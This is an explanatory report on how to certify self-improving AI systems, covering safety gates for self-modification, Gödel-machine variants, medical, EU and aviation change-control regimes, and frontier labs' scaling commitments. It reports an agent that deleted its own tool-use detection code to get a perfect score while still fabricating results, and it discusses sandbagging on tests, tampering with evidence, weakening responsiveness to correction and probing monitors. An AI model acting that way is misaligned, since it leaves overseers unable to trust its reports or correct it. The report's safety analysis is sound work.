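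Some responses don't need a sharp threshold. A company can gradually increase its security budget or the number of people reviewing AI-written code. But it either starts a training run or doesn't, so that decision needs a cutoff on the capability scale.

A sharp line gives a company with an estimate of 1.97 a reason to look for an analysis that gives 1.9. Fixing the index, the baseline and the method in advance would make that harder. The required confidence matters just as much. With the interval used above, lowering it from 50% to 10% has the same effect as lowering the limit from 2 to 1.63. A rule that gives only the limit therefore leaves much of the decision to whoever applies it.

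## Approving each change a system makes to itself

A test result can go out of date when a system rewrites itself, so the developer can put every proposed change through a safety gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects the change before it takes effect. Gates can produce errors, and even rare errors accumulate over a long series of changes.

### How rare errors add up

Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 0.1% of harmful changes, and its errors are independent. After 1,000 harmful proposals, the chance that it has accepted at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. After 5,000, it is over 99%. If one proposal in ten is harmful, it takes ten times as many proposals to reach these probabilities. With any constant error rate above zero, the gate eventually accepts a harmful change.

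A gate that has to work indefinitely must therefore keep getting stricter. Suppose its chance of accepting a harmful change at the nth proposal is 0.01/n². That is 1% for the first proposal, 0.25% for the second and 0.01% for the tenth. Over infinitely many proposals, these chances add up to 0.01 × π²/6, or about 1.6%, so the chance of ever accepting a harmful change stays below 2%.

A gate could also achieve this by rejecting everything. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, therefore requires a gate to meet two conditions at once:

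δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + … is infinite

Here δₙ is the chance that the gate accepts the nth proposal if it is harmful, and gₙ is the chance that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. If the δₙ have a finite sum, there is some chance that the gate never accepts a harmful change. The system never stops improving if the gₙ have an infinite sum, assuming that the safe changes are also useful.

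### Why gates that classify changes fall short

A classifier looks at some features of a proposed change and accepts it if they look safe enough. Scrivens proves that no classifier can meet both conditions under these assumptions:

- Safe and harmful changes overlap, so that wherever safe changes occur among the possible feature values, harmful ones can occur too.
- The Rényi divergence, a statistical measure of how much the two groups differ, is finite at a high enough order.
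- The system keeps proposing the same mix of changes over time.
- The changes adjust continuous quantities, such as a model's weights.
- δₙ shrinks at least as fast as c/n^p, for some constant c and some p greater than 1.

The proof rests on an inequality:

gₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

The constants C and β depend on how much the groups overlap, and β lies between 0 and 1. If β is 2/3 and δₙ shrinks like 1/n², then gₙ must shrink at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3), whose sum over n is finite.

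To accept fewer harmful changes, a gate has to narrow the range of feature values it accepts. This also excludes some safe changes, because the feature values of safe and harmful changes overlap. For the total error from accepting harmful changes to stay finite, the range has to narrow so quickly that the gate soon excludes nearly all safe changes.

The effect is severe even for the best possible classifier. Suppose the features of safe and harmful changes follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. With the schedule 0.01/n², the gate accepts a safe change 9% of the time if it is the first proposal and 0.3% of the time if it is the tenth. Over an endless series of safe proposals, it would accept an average of about 0.25 changes in total.

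The proof doesn't cover schedules in which δₙ shrinks very slowly, such as 1/(n (ln n)²). A classifier could in principle meet both conditions on such a schedule, so Scrivens also calculates the most a classifier can achieve in a limited number of steps. The table assumes the same bell curves and lets the errors add up to 1. The last column is for a gate that accepts half of all safe changes and no harmful ones.

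| Proposals | Error rate on harmful changes | Safe changes accepted by the best classifier | Accepted by an error-free gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 18 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 33 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 87 | 500,000 |

The second row has the same error rate as the example with the 63% chance of failure. Even a gate with an error rate that high would accept only 18 of 1,000 safe changes.

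The real overlap may be greater. In three physical control systems, Scrivens measured a separation of only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. At 0.09, the best classifier would accept fewer than two safe changes in a million. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tried 18 classifiers on a small self-improving controller. None met both conditions, not even those that had classified all their training examples correctly.

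### A region where every change is safe

Scrivens's way out is to accept a change only with a mathematical guarantee that it is safe. Suppose someone has thoroughly checked one version of a robot's controller and found that it always stays at least a distance m from any obstacle. Suppose also that a change of size s can't shift the robot's path by more than L × s. Then every change smaller than

r = m / L

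is safe, because it can't use up the whole margin. The gate only has to measure how far the new version is from the approved one. In a test with a 240-parameter controller, all 200 changes inside this radius were safe.

The approach has also worked, in a limited sense, on the language model GPT-2. All 50 changes that Scrivens sampled inside the radius passed the safety check, and the gate accepted about 35% of safe changes overall. However, a change counted as safe as long as it did not make the model more than twice as bad at predicting text, by a standard measure. Scrivens estimated L from random trials, with a fivefold margin, so the guarantee holds only if that estimate was high enough. In the companion paper's test on a larger model, a stricter set of 50 prompts found 20 violations that a simpler check had missed.

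Verifying is more like classifying than it first appears, because the distance gate also accepts or rejects changes according to a measured feature. The theorem does not apply to the gate because no harmful changes lie inside the radius, so the overlap assumption fails there. A classifier that used distance as a feature could draw the same boundary. The main difficulty is identifying a region that contains no harmful changes, which is much harder when the requirement is "does not deceive its users" than when it is "does not hit a wall".

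The 500,000 acceptances in the table are all for small variations on one approved version, so they can't build on one another for long. To move further, the system needs a new approved version, and somebody has to repeat the resource-intensive check. For a language model with seven billion parameters, the radius that Scrivens could derive mathematically allows only about two training steps.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

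Requiring a proof before each change is a much older idea. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program with two parts, one that works on its task and one that searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, the known properties of its environment and the utility it is meant to maximise. It then searches for a possible rewrite and a proof that making the rewrite immediately would yield more utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

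If the machine leaves its code alone, it can still find a better rewrite later. A proof must therefore show that making the rewrite now is better than continuing to search, so the machine doesn't simply take the first small gain it finds. Schmidhuber shows that each rewrite is the best choice available to the machine, given its axioms and resources.

The machine must ignore some useful rewrites even with unlimited computing power, because any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove (Gödel's incompleteness theorem). A real machine must also ignore any rewrite that it can't prove useful with the time and memory it has.

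The more practical limit is that the axioms have to describe the world. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, give the example of adding a new testing tool to a coding agent. A tool designed for one set-up may confuse the agent in another, even if it seems obviously useful, and nobody can prove in advance whether it will help. The proof would also concern utility rather than safety, so if the utility function omitted some harm, the machine could correctly prove that a harmful rewrite was useful.

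### Statistical evidence instead of proof

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test on fresh data. The developer chooses a total chance of error for the system's whole life, say 5%, and spends it gradually. The kth test may wrongly accept a change that brings no improvement with probability at most

0.05 / (k(k + 1))

These allowances add up to exactly 5% over an endless series of tests. A failed or interrupted test also uses up its allowance, so the system can't get an uncounted attempt by restarting.

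As the allowances shrink, the tests need more evidence, but not as much more as one might expect. The sufficient number of comparisons between the old and new versions is about

(2 / μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

where μ is the improvement, α is the allowance and β is the chance of missing the improvement. For a gain of five percentage points and a 90% chance of noticing it, the first test needs about 9,500 comparisons. By the millionth test the allowance has fallen to 5 in 100 trillion, but about 40,000 comparisons are enough.

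This result is far more encouraging than Scrivens's ceiling of 87 acceptances in a million. The two are compatible because Scrivens assumes a limit on how well the evidence can separate safe changes from harmful ones, whereas Wu and colleagues' gate can collect more evidence for each later change. A gate can therefore become stricter without rejecting nearly every change, as long as more testing keeps helping to tell safe changes from harmful ones.

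Detecting rare harms requires many comparisons. For a difference of one case in a thousand, the formula gives about 24 million at the first test, although sharper methods would need far fewer. More testing of the same kind also wouldn't reveal a harm that the test cases never provoke.

Skipping the stricter test is risky too. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which a program adjusted its own numerical settings over 40 rounds. A gate that used only a quick check on eight sample tasks accepted at least one change that brought no improvement in 76.5% of the runs. That count includes changes that had no effect as well as harmful ones.

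Wu and colleagues credit earlier research on medical prediction models with identifying a related problem called "bio-creep", in which many small losses can accumulate because each update only has to be almost as good as the last. A rule that lets each update be one point worse than its predecessor permits a loss of ten points over ten updates. Zheng and colleagues avoid this in ReSI, the safety-training loop described earlier, by setting limits on lost ability relative to the original model.

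### What self-modifying agents have changed

Most working systems use much weaker tests to approve changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine can keep a new agent that scores worse than its parent. It added a tool for replacing specific text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. It also began making several attempts at a problem and having another model choose the best. Its score on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

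Some of these improvements carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of a sample of repair tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents. A gate that required every change to be an improvement would have rejected both, ending the line that led to the best agent. Developers can avoid this by letting a system explore worse versions in a sandbox, but requiring the result to pass a strict gate before anyone uses it for real work.

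In another experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine produced an agent that got a perfect score without doing the task. The underlying model sometimes made up results from tools it had never run. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code print markers whenever it really used a tool, and checked whether the model had copied the markers into its text. After only two rounds of changes, the agent got its perfect score by deleting the code that printed the markers, although its instructions told it not to change them. The model still made up results, but the check no longer detected them. An agent that had made real progress on the problem scored lower, at 1.67 out of 2.

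The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agent could see the code. Hiding it was not enough, however, because the agent could still edit the records the code relied on.

### The newer successors

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. An agent's own score may poorly predict how useful it will be as a starting point for further changes.

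*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) builds on that system. Its agent compares its failures on several tasks to find a common cause, and studies how agents from other lines handled the same task. By changing only its scaffold, the agent raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The gain with Qwen is much larger than the original Darwin system's, but the two systems used different models, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the better search.

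In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite the procedure that proposes changes to it. Over time the agents added a memory for earlier findings and a tracker of which changes had helped. In one test, agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots built new agents to grade mathematics. After 50 rounds the best new grader scored 0.63, while the original procedure produced one that scored 0. Transferring only the improved procedure, without the agent that does the tasks, gave almost the same result (0.62).

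That is good evidence that the system had become better at improving agents. But the original agent scored 0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The advantage also shrank over 200 rounds in which the procedure was free to keep changing. By the end, runs that started from evolved agents reached 0.64 and runs that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers kept the tests and the choice of parents fixed, and they write that the results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

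Other recent designs are closer to a real gate. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model proposes limited edits to its harness (another name for the scaffold). The system accepts an edit only if performance does not drop on either the tasks the model has learned from or tasks withheld from it, and developers can reverse each change. Scores rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping the evaluator, audit logs and permissions where the agent cannot edit them, and the agent that deleted its markers shows why this is needed. The paper also warns that updating a model's weights makes earlier checks of its harness obsolete, because the model then fails in different ways.

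### Certifying how a system learns

An approval check that tests only behaviour can miss a change that makes the system harder to correct later. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that certification should therefore cover a system's learning mechanisms as well as its current behaviour. They want a system to remain "teachable", meaning that people can still correct it with a reasonable amount of feedback after any permitted series of changes to itself.

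They describe three ways in which a system could lose this property while behaving well in tests. It might lose the internal concepts that a correction depends on, such as deception or consent. It might change its learning rule to give more weight to rewards for completing tasks and less to human corrections. Or it might change how it chooses among future edits, so that it rejects those that would make it easier to correct. None of these requires hostility to people, because if corrections tend to lower a system's score, changes that weaken corrections will tend to raise it.

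A result from learning theory supports part of the argument. The usual guarantees that a learner will generalise from a limited number of examples hold only if the learner's complexity is bounded. A system that keeps expanding itself could treat each correction as an exception, and so behave correctly in the cases people have shown it but not in similar ones.

Wang and colleagues propose a gate that approves a change only if it preserves or improves performance and keeps the system's response to correction above a minimum. To check the response to correction, an evaluator could give copies of the old and new versions the same corrections and measure how much each improves on fresh cases. The system must not be able to edit the gate.

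Their experimental support is thin. In a small artificial task, they compared a learner that stopped training at a fixed limit with one that continued. The two had almost identical accuracy (91.7% and 91.5%). The same corrections then raised the first learner's accuracy by 0.50 percentage points and the second's by 0.44. The second gain is 12% smaller, but the difference is only 0.06 points, and each gain has an uncertainty of more than 0.3 points. The experiment also involved no self-modification, since the researchers decided when to stop training.

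The argument is still persuasive because it doesn't depend on this experiment. Two systems can behave identically today and respond differently to correction tomorrow, and a test of today's behaviour can't distinguish them. One objection is that keeping a system easy to change may reduce its performance. Wang and colleagues accept this and compare the loss to a car's braking distance. It also creates a security risk, because a system that responds readily to correction may respond just as readily to somebody who has stolen access.

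### Do the theorems apply to real laboratories?

Scrivens's theorem concerns an endless series of changes, whereas a laboratory might adopt ten major changes a year. If its reviewers accept 1% of harmful changes, the chance that they accept at least one in a year is below 10%, even if all ten are harmful. Scrivens also acknowledges that a classifier may be good enough for about 100 steps or fewer.

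Large changes also justify more testing. With the bell curves one standard deviation apart, a gate that accepts 1% of unsafe changes accepts only 9% of safe ones. If months of tests and review could increase the separation to three standard deviations, the gate would accept 75% of safe changes. The laboratory would then have a workable gate without needing a mathematical proof.

The calculation should count every version submitted to the gate, as Wu and colleagues do, rather than only the versions adopted. A laboratory may try hundreds of versions and adopt the one that passes its tests with the best score. If a gate wrongly accepts 1% of harmful versions and a system submits 100 of them, the chance that at least one passes is again about 63%. Some products also change much more often than a laboratory's main models. Cursor can update Composer every five hours, which would be about 1,750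 updates a year.

Human review doesn't remove the problem, because reviewers also judge changes on incomplete evidence. Unlike a fixed classifier, they can ask new questions when something looks odd. But their errors are unlikely to be independent. If no reviewer understands a new training method, the same fault could get through many times.

The theorems also assume that the system keeps proposing similar changes. A more capable model will propose different ones, and some may be harder for people to judge. Scrivens extends the result to a changing mix of proposals, but only if the difference between safe and harmful changes stays within a limit and the error rate falls faster. Scrivens's distance gate is even less suitable for large changes, because a newly trained model is too far from the old one to pass it.

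Requiring the total risk from all changes to be finite is stricter than necessary when a laboratory can notice a harmful change and restore the previous version. The requirement makes more sense for changes whose effects a rollback can't undo, such as giving a model the access it needs to copy its own weights elsewhere. A laboratory could reasonably use a quick test for reversible experiments and save its strictest tests for irreversible changes.

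## How medicine, aviation and vehicle rules treat systems that learn

Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and cars already decide which changes to an approved product need a new review. Software that reads medical scans may improve each time its manufacturer retrains it, and a full review of every version could keep better versions from patients for months. To avoid this delay, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises some changes before the manufacturer makes them.

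### The FDA's change control plans

In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to a device and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and if it authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress wrote them into law. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025.

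A recent example is GE HealthCare's MIM Contour, which outlines organs on scans so that clinicians can plan radiotherapy. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) calls the software "self-updating", but a predetermined change control plan can also cover updates that people make by hand. If the manufacturer of a similar product wants to retrain it for a new type of scanner, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends a plan in three parts.

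The description of modifications lists each planned change. Here it might state that the manufacturer will retrain the model on scans from the new machine without changing the software's purpose. A promise to "improve accuracy" would be too vague. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) calls for plans to be "focused and bounded", with every change inside the device's original intended use.

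The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the pass marks. The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. For outlines, a common measure of quality is

overlap = 2 × shared area / (software's area + expert's area)

which is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't touch. Suppose the authorised version averages 0.85 on the old scanners. The protocol might require 95% confidence that the new version has lost no more than 0.01 there. With 200 test patients, and a standard deviation of 0.05 in the difference between the two versions, the margin of error is 1.645 × 0.05 / √200, or about 0.006. A measured loss of 0.002 passes, because the true loss is then very probably below 0.008. A measured loss of 0.006 fails, although it is smaller than 0.01, because the true loss could easily be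 0.012.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. IMDRF suggests comparing the software after each change with the original version, which helps prevent bio-creep. US law has a similar protection between products. Many devices reach the market because their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version of the older one from before any changes under the plan.

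When the retrained model is ready, the manufacturer checks whether its plan lists the change and whether it has followed the protocol and met the pass marks, according to the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025). If both are true, it can release the update and record what it did. Otherwise it has to assess the change under the ordinary rules, which usually means a new submission. The manufacturer can't simply lower the pass mark, because revising a plan generally needs fresh authorisation too. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek a seizure or a court injunction.

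The FDA also assesses the manufacturer. For devices that need premarket approval, its strictest route, the agency must refuse a plan if the manufacturer's methods and controls don't meet its quality rules. A certificate for a self-improving AI system would need a similar check, since the speed of the improvement loop depends on the laboratory as well as the model.

Most manufacturers of AI medical devices don't yet use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, which reports on a study of devices from 2023 to 2025. Writing a plan takes more preparation and can delay a product's launch, and a company benefits little if it can't predict what it will want to change.

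### Generative AI and the limits of planning

Generative AI fits this approach less well because it can give different outputs for the same input, and because a device may rely on a model that another company may update often. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might evaluate such devices. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a request for views that does not change policy.

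According to Covington, the FDA wants manufacturers to evaluate the finished device, even if another company supplies the model inside it. The agency asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates of that model, for example through contracts or technical controls. This partly answers the question of which object to certify, but it leaves the manufacturer responsible for changes it didn't make and may not be able to inspect.

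The paper also discusses accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A manufacturer could repeat its original tests at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real use, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* argues that this would save companies time and money while giving the FDA more evidence. That may be true over a device's lifetime, but patients would be using the device while the evidence was being collected. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

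### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

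The Act has explicit rules for systems that keep learning after sale. A change to such a system or its performance is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the documents for the first assessment. The provider must also guard against feedback loops that reinforce bias. For example, a recruitment system might recommend applicants and then learn from which of them managers interviewed.

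The EU AI Act differs from the FDA's approach mainly in who approves the plan. For many high-risk uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it can draw up its own list of permitted changes and then judge whether an update is on it. The Act's rule on permitted changes also wouldn't cover most of what matters for self-improvement, because AI research is not among the high-risk uses and providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

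### Aircraft and cars

Aviation is stricter about learning during operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's first guidance on machine learning, from 2021, covered only models that the developer trains offline and freezes before approval. The 2024 revision extended the guidance from systems that assist people to systems that work in a team with them, but still required the model to be frozen. In November 2025, the agency proposed formal specifications that build on this guidance.

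An aircraft manufacturer can still improve a model by retraining it on the ground, verifying the new version and getting the change approved. An approved design organisation can sign off minor changes itself, while major ones generally go to the agency. If models learned in flight instead, an airline with 100 aircraft could soon have 100 different models, none of them covered by the original tests.

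The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations addresses the same problem by controlling software versions. Under its Regulation No. 156, from 2021, a manufacturer must be able to identify the software relevant to a vehicle's approval. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects anything the authority approved and, if so, seek an extension or a new approval. A car that rewrote its own braking software on the road would bypass that check. However, a manufacturer can collect data from its cars, retrain a model centrally and send out the result as an update.

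The forum has since given more weight to the manufacturer's processes and to evidence from the road. In January 2026, its experts agreed on a draft global regulation on automated driving that relies on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring in service. But the manufacturer, not the vehicle, still decides on each change.

### Certifying an envelope

All these rules follow roughly the same principle. The certifier approves one version of a product and a range of permitted changes to it. Any change outside that range needs further approval. The aviation rules permit no learning during flight. The manufacturer monitors the product in use, and the authority can restrict it or withdraw approval if the evidence is unfavourable. Unlike the mathematically safe regions in Scrivens's work, the ranges of permitted changes are based mostly on tests and engineering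 judgement.

Withdrawing approval on evidence requires knowing which version caused the harm. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) lists continuous learning among four features of AI that make it hard to prove what caused an injury. Under the EU product liability rules of the time, victims could claim against a producer for a defect present when the product went on the market. If a cleaning robot has been learning for a year, its current behaviour may give little evidence of whether the defect was there at the start. The manufacturer therefore has to keep old versions and a log of every change.

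### Keeping a safety case up to date

A product's safety case also has to change when the product does. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, the safety argument largely stays the same across design changes and certification cycles. AI undermines this stability because developers may discover an ability only after training, and a system's owner may not control updates to the model inside it. There may also be no settled standard of correct behaviour, in which case the argument becomes that the system is no worse than what it replaces.

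Lee and colleagues propose software that updates the safety case after every round of design or testing and keeps each piece of evidence linked to the risk it addresses. A government body or accredited third party would check each version, and a registry would store it so auditors could trace changes.

Those links are useful because one change rarely makes all the evidence out of date. A safety case for a model that does AI research might rely on the evidence below.

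| Evidence | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|
| The model failed tests of a dangerous ability | New weights, a better scaffold or a much larger token budget |
| Monitoring caught most staged attempts at sabotage | A model better at hiding, or any change to the monitor |
| An audit of who can copy the weights | New permissions or storage, though not new weights alone |
| Six months of use without a serious incident | Wider access or a new kind of task |

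Automatic updating works well for numerical evidence, such as a test score, but less well for the reasoning that connects the number to the claim. If a new model scores below the limit because it has recognised the test, the software could mark the claim as supported even though the argument for it no longer holds. A person would have to notice that an assumption had failed, which is much harder than rerunning the test.

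### Does this work for self-improving models?

A change plan must describe the future product. A company can often do this for a small update. Cursor, for example, could state that each new version of Composer will use the same training signal, tools and permissions, and will stay within a set range on its tests. For a new generation of models, a laboratory can describe the training run but can't reliably list what the model will be able to do. Lenz identifies a related gap in the FDA's discussion paper, which bases pass marks on a device's design requirements but doesn't explain how to write those requirements for generative AI.

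A medical plan mainly sets a minimum, and nobody objects if the software outlines a tumour better than expected. A plan for a model that does AI research would also need a maximum, because an unexpectedly large improvement might be a reason to end the approval. Maximums are harder to enforce. A model has to demonstrate a capability to pass a minimum, but it can stay under a maximum simply because testers failed to draw out its full ability or because it underperformed on purpose.

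The change also has to be testable before it takes effect. The scan software's manufacturer can compare every version's outlines with those drawn by experts. A company can also run a fixed set of tests on small updates to a general model, if the tests are quick. METR's time-horizon tests take at least a week, long enough for Cursor to release more than 30 versions of Composer at its fastest rate. With a new generation of model, the more serious problem is that the old tests may be too easy, and the company then has to build new ones before it can apply its own pass marks.

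Medical plans assume a bounded use, but a general model has no single intended use. A laboratory can set bounds for internal use by restricting what the model may do, for example by letting it run experiments up to a certain size but not change the code that monitors it. A small update can leave the effect of these restrictions almost unchanged, but a more capable new generation can do much more with the same permissions. Unlike software that outlines organs, the model also helps develop its successor, which the certificate doesn't cover.

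Finally, someone at the certifier has to understand the change. IMDRF acknowledges that plans already make reviews more complex, and suggests limiting the number of changes in each plan to keep reviews manageable. A certifier could compare two versions of Composer with the help of the company's records. Assessing a model would be much harder if other AI systems had largely developed its training method, particularly if the company's own staff only partly understood that method.

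Monitoring and withdrawal depend on being able to undo the harm. A hospital can go back to last month's software, and an AI laboratory can restore an earlier model. But the laboratory can't recover stolen weights, and it would struggle to discard months of research that a faulty model had influenced.

### The case for extending the approach

Some researchers think certification can handle much larger changes if it relies less on the model. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose this for cars and drones in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. A monitor checks the learned controller, and when it detects an unsafe action, a simpler, verified controller takes over. Written contracts state what each component may assume and what conditions its outputs should meet, and engineers revise the contracts as the model changes. The most important guarantees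 then come from the monitor and the fallback controller, so a manufacturer could replace the model without losing all its safety evidence.

A laboratory could copy part of this approach by preventing any AI system from starting a training run above a set size without a person's approval, and a certifier could check that the barrier works. This is probably the most promising way to extend certification to new generations. But unlike an ordinary autopilot, an AI model might look for weaknesses in its monitor. An unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, so the laboratory would have to test its barriers again with each more capable model. A drone's monitor can also measure the distance to an obstacle, but no comparable measure shows whether a new training method will make the next model deceptive. Zheng and colleagues list writing specifications and certifying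 systems over their whole life among the open research problems.

Lenz describes the evaluation proposed in the FDA's discussion paper as modelled on how doctors qualify, with training, a licence, supervised practice and periodic reassessment. Doctors keep learning after they qualify without needing approval for each thing they learn. A licence of this kind would suit a general model better than a list of permitted changes. However, it works for doctors partly because a doctor's abilities change slowly and their mistakes reach a limited number of patients. A new model generation can be much more capable than the last and run in thousands of copies on its first day.

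A regulator could combine these methods by allowing small updates under a plan and treating each new generation as a new product. The FDA already does something like this, because a plan applies only to the version of the device it was authorised with. Timing would be difficult, because the FDA aims to decide most ordinary device applications within about 90 days of its own review time, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

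## What crossing the threshold changes, and who decides

Anthropic did not have to stop anything when it declared on 10 November 2026 that it had met its self-improvement threshold. Zinner notes that in the same filing the company was still "evaluating the implications". The effect of crossing a threshold depends on what the company promised beforehand, what the law requires, and whether anyone outside the company can enforce those promises or the law.

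### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) pairs the threshold with two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to carry out the first set whatever its competitors do. It will fund ambitious security research, test Claude systematically for dangerous tendencies, and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards. It will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Its risk reports will describe progress on these measures, and at least one outside expert will review the reports.

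Anthropic had completed one of these measures before the declaration. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by 6 October the company had built an automated system to attack its own safeguards and had compared the system with the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. But this measure concerned filters against chemical and biological weapons, and those filters do little about a model that speeds up work on its successor.

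The second set contains Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry and is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a major state couldn't cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, and the possibility that the model has dangerous goals. By then AI may have produced much of the evidence, so analysts should allow for the possibility that a model has tampered with it. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

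OpenAI's framework requires stronger security controls at its High level. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security good enough for that level. One critic thought a laboratory might reach Critical only after about three years' worth of progress, so the halt could come very late.

Google DeepMind recommends stronger security at its critical levels and reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of them. In September 2025 it extended that review to large-scale internal use of models that reach its research levels. This is closer to what self-improvement requires, but Google DeepMind judges its own safety case.

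### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, also included a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A trial with laboratory experiments also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Governments had been slow to act. Some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to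 implement alone, since the research organisation RAND describes its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic rejected the option of keeping the pledge but defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, because it considered this contrary to the spirit of the policy. It also argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

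Critics saw the pledge as the centre of the policy. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-executive director Sarah Myers West described it as a promise to stop building if the tools outpaced Anthropic's ability to control them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

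That reply is accurate, but it mostly shows that the original pledge was weaker than many people thought. A company makes an if-then commitment in advance because stopping will look much less attractive once the condition is met. Anthropic withdrew this one less than nine months before it declared that a threshold had been crossed. Ambiguous tests are a poor reason for withdrawing it, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can put the safeguards in place anyway, as Anthropic says it did for biology. The argument about competitors is better, but it supports making the pledge depend on what they do rather than dropping it.

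### Six weeks and fourteen days

In October Anthropic still seemed unwilling to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's prospectus as saying that slowing down had to be industry-wide, and that its core business plan was to "close the loop" of self-improvement. But on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several steps the company was taking on its own.

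Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its own security and the model's alignment. As an experiment, it also planned to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. It reportedly delayed the full internal deployment of one model (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026) and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

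*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagreed, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives their estimates of how much later AI would reach certain abilities.

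| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining postponed by six weeks | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
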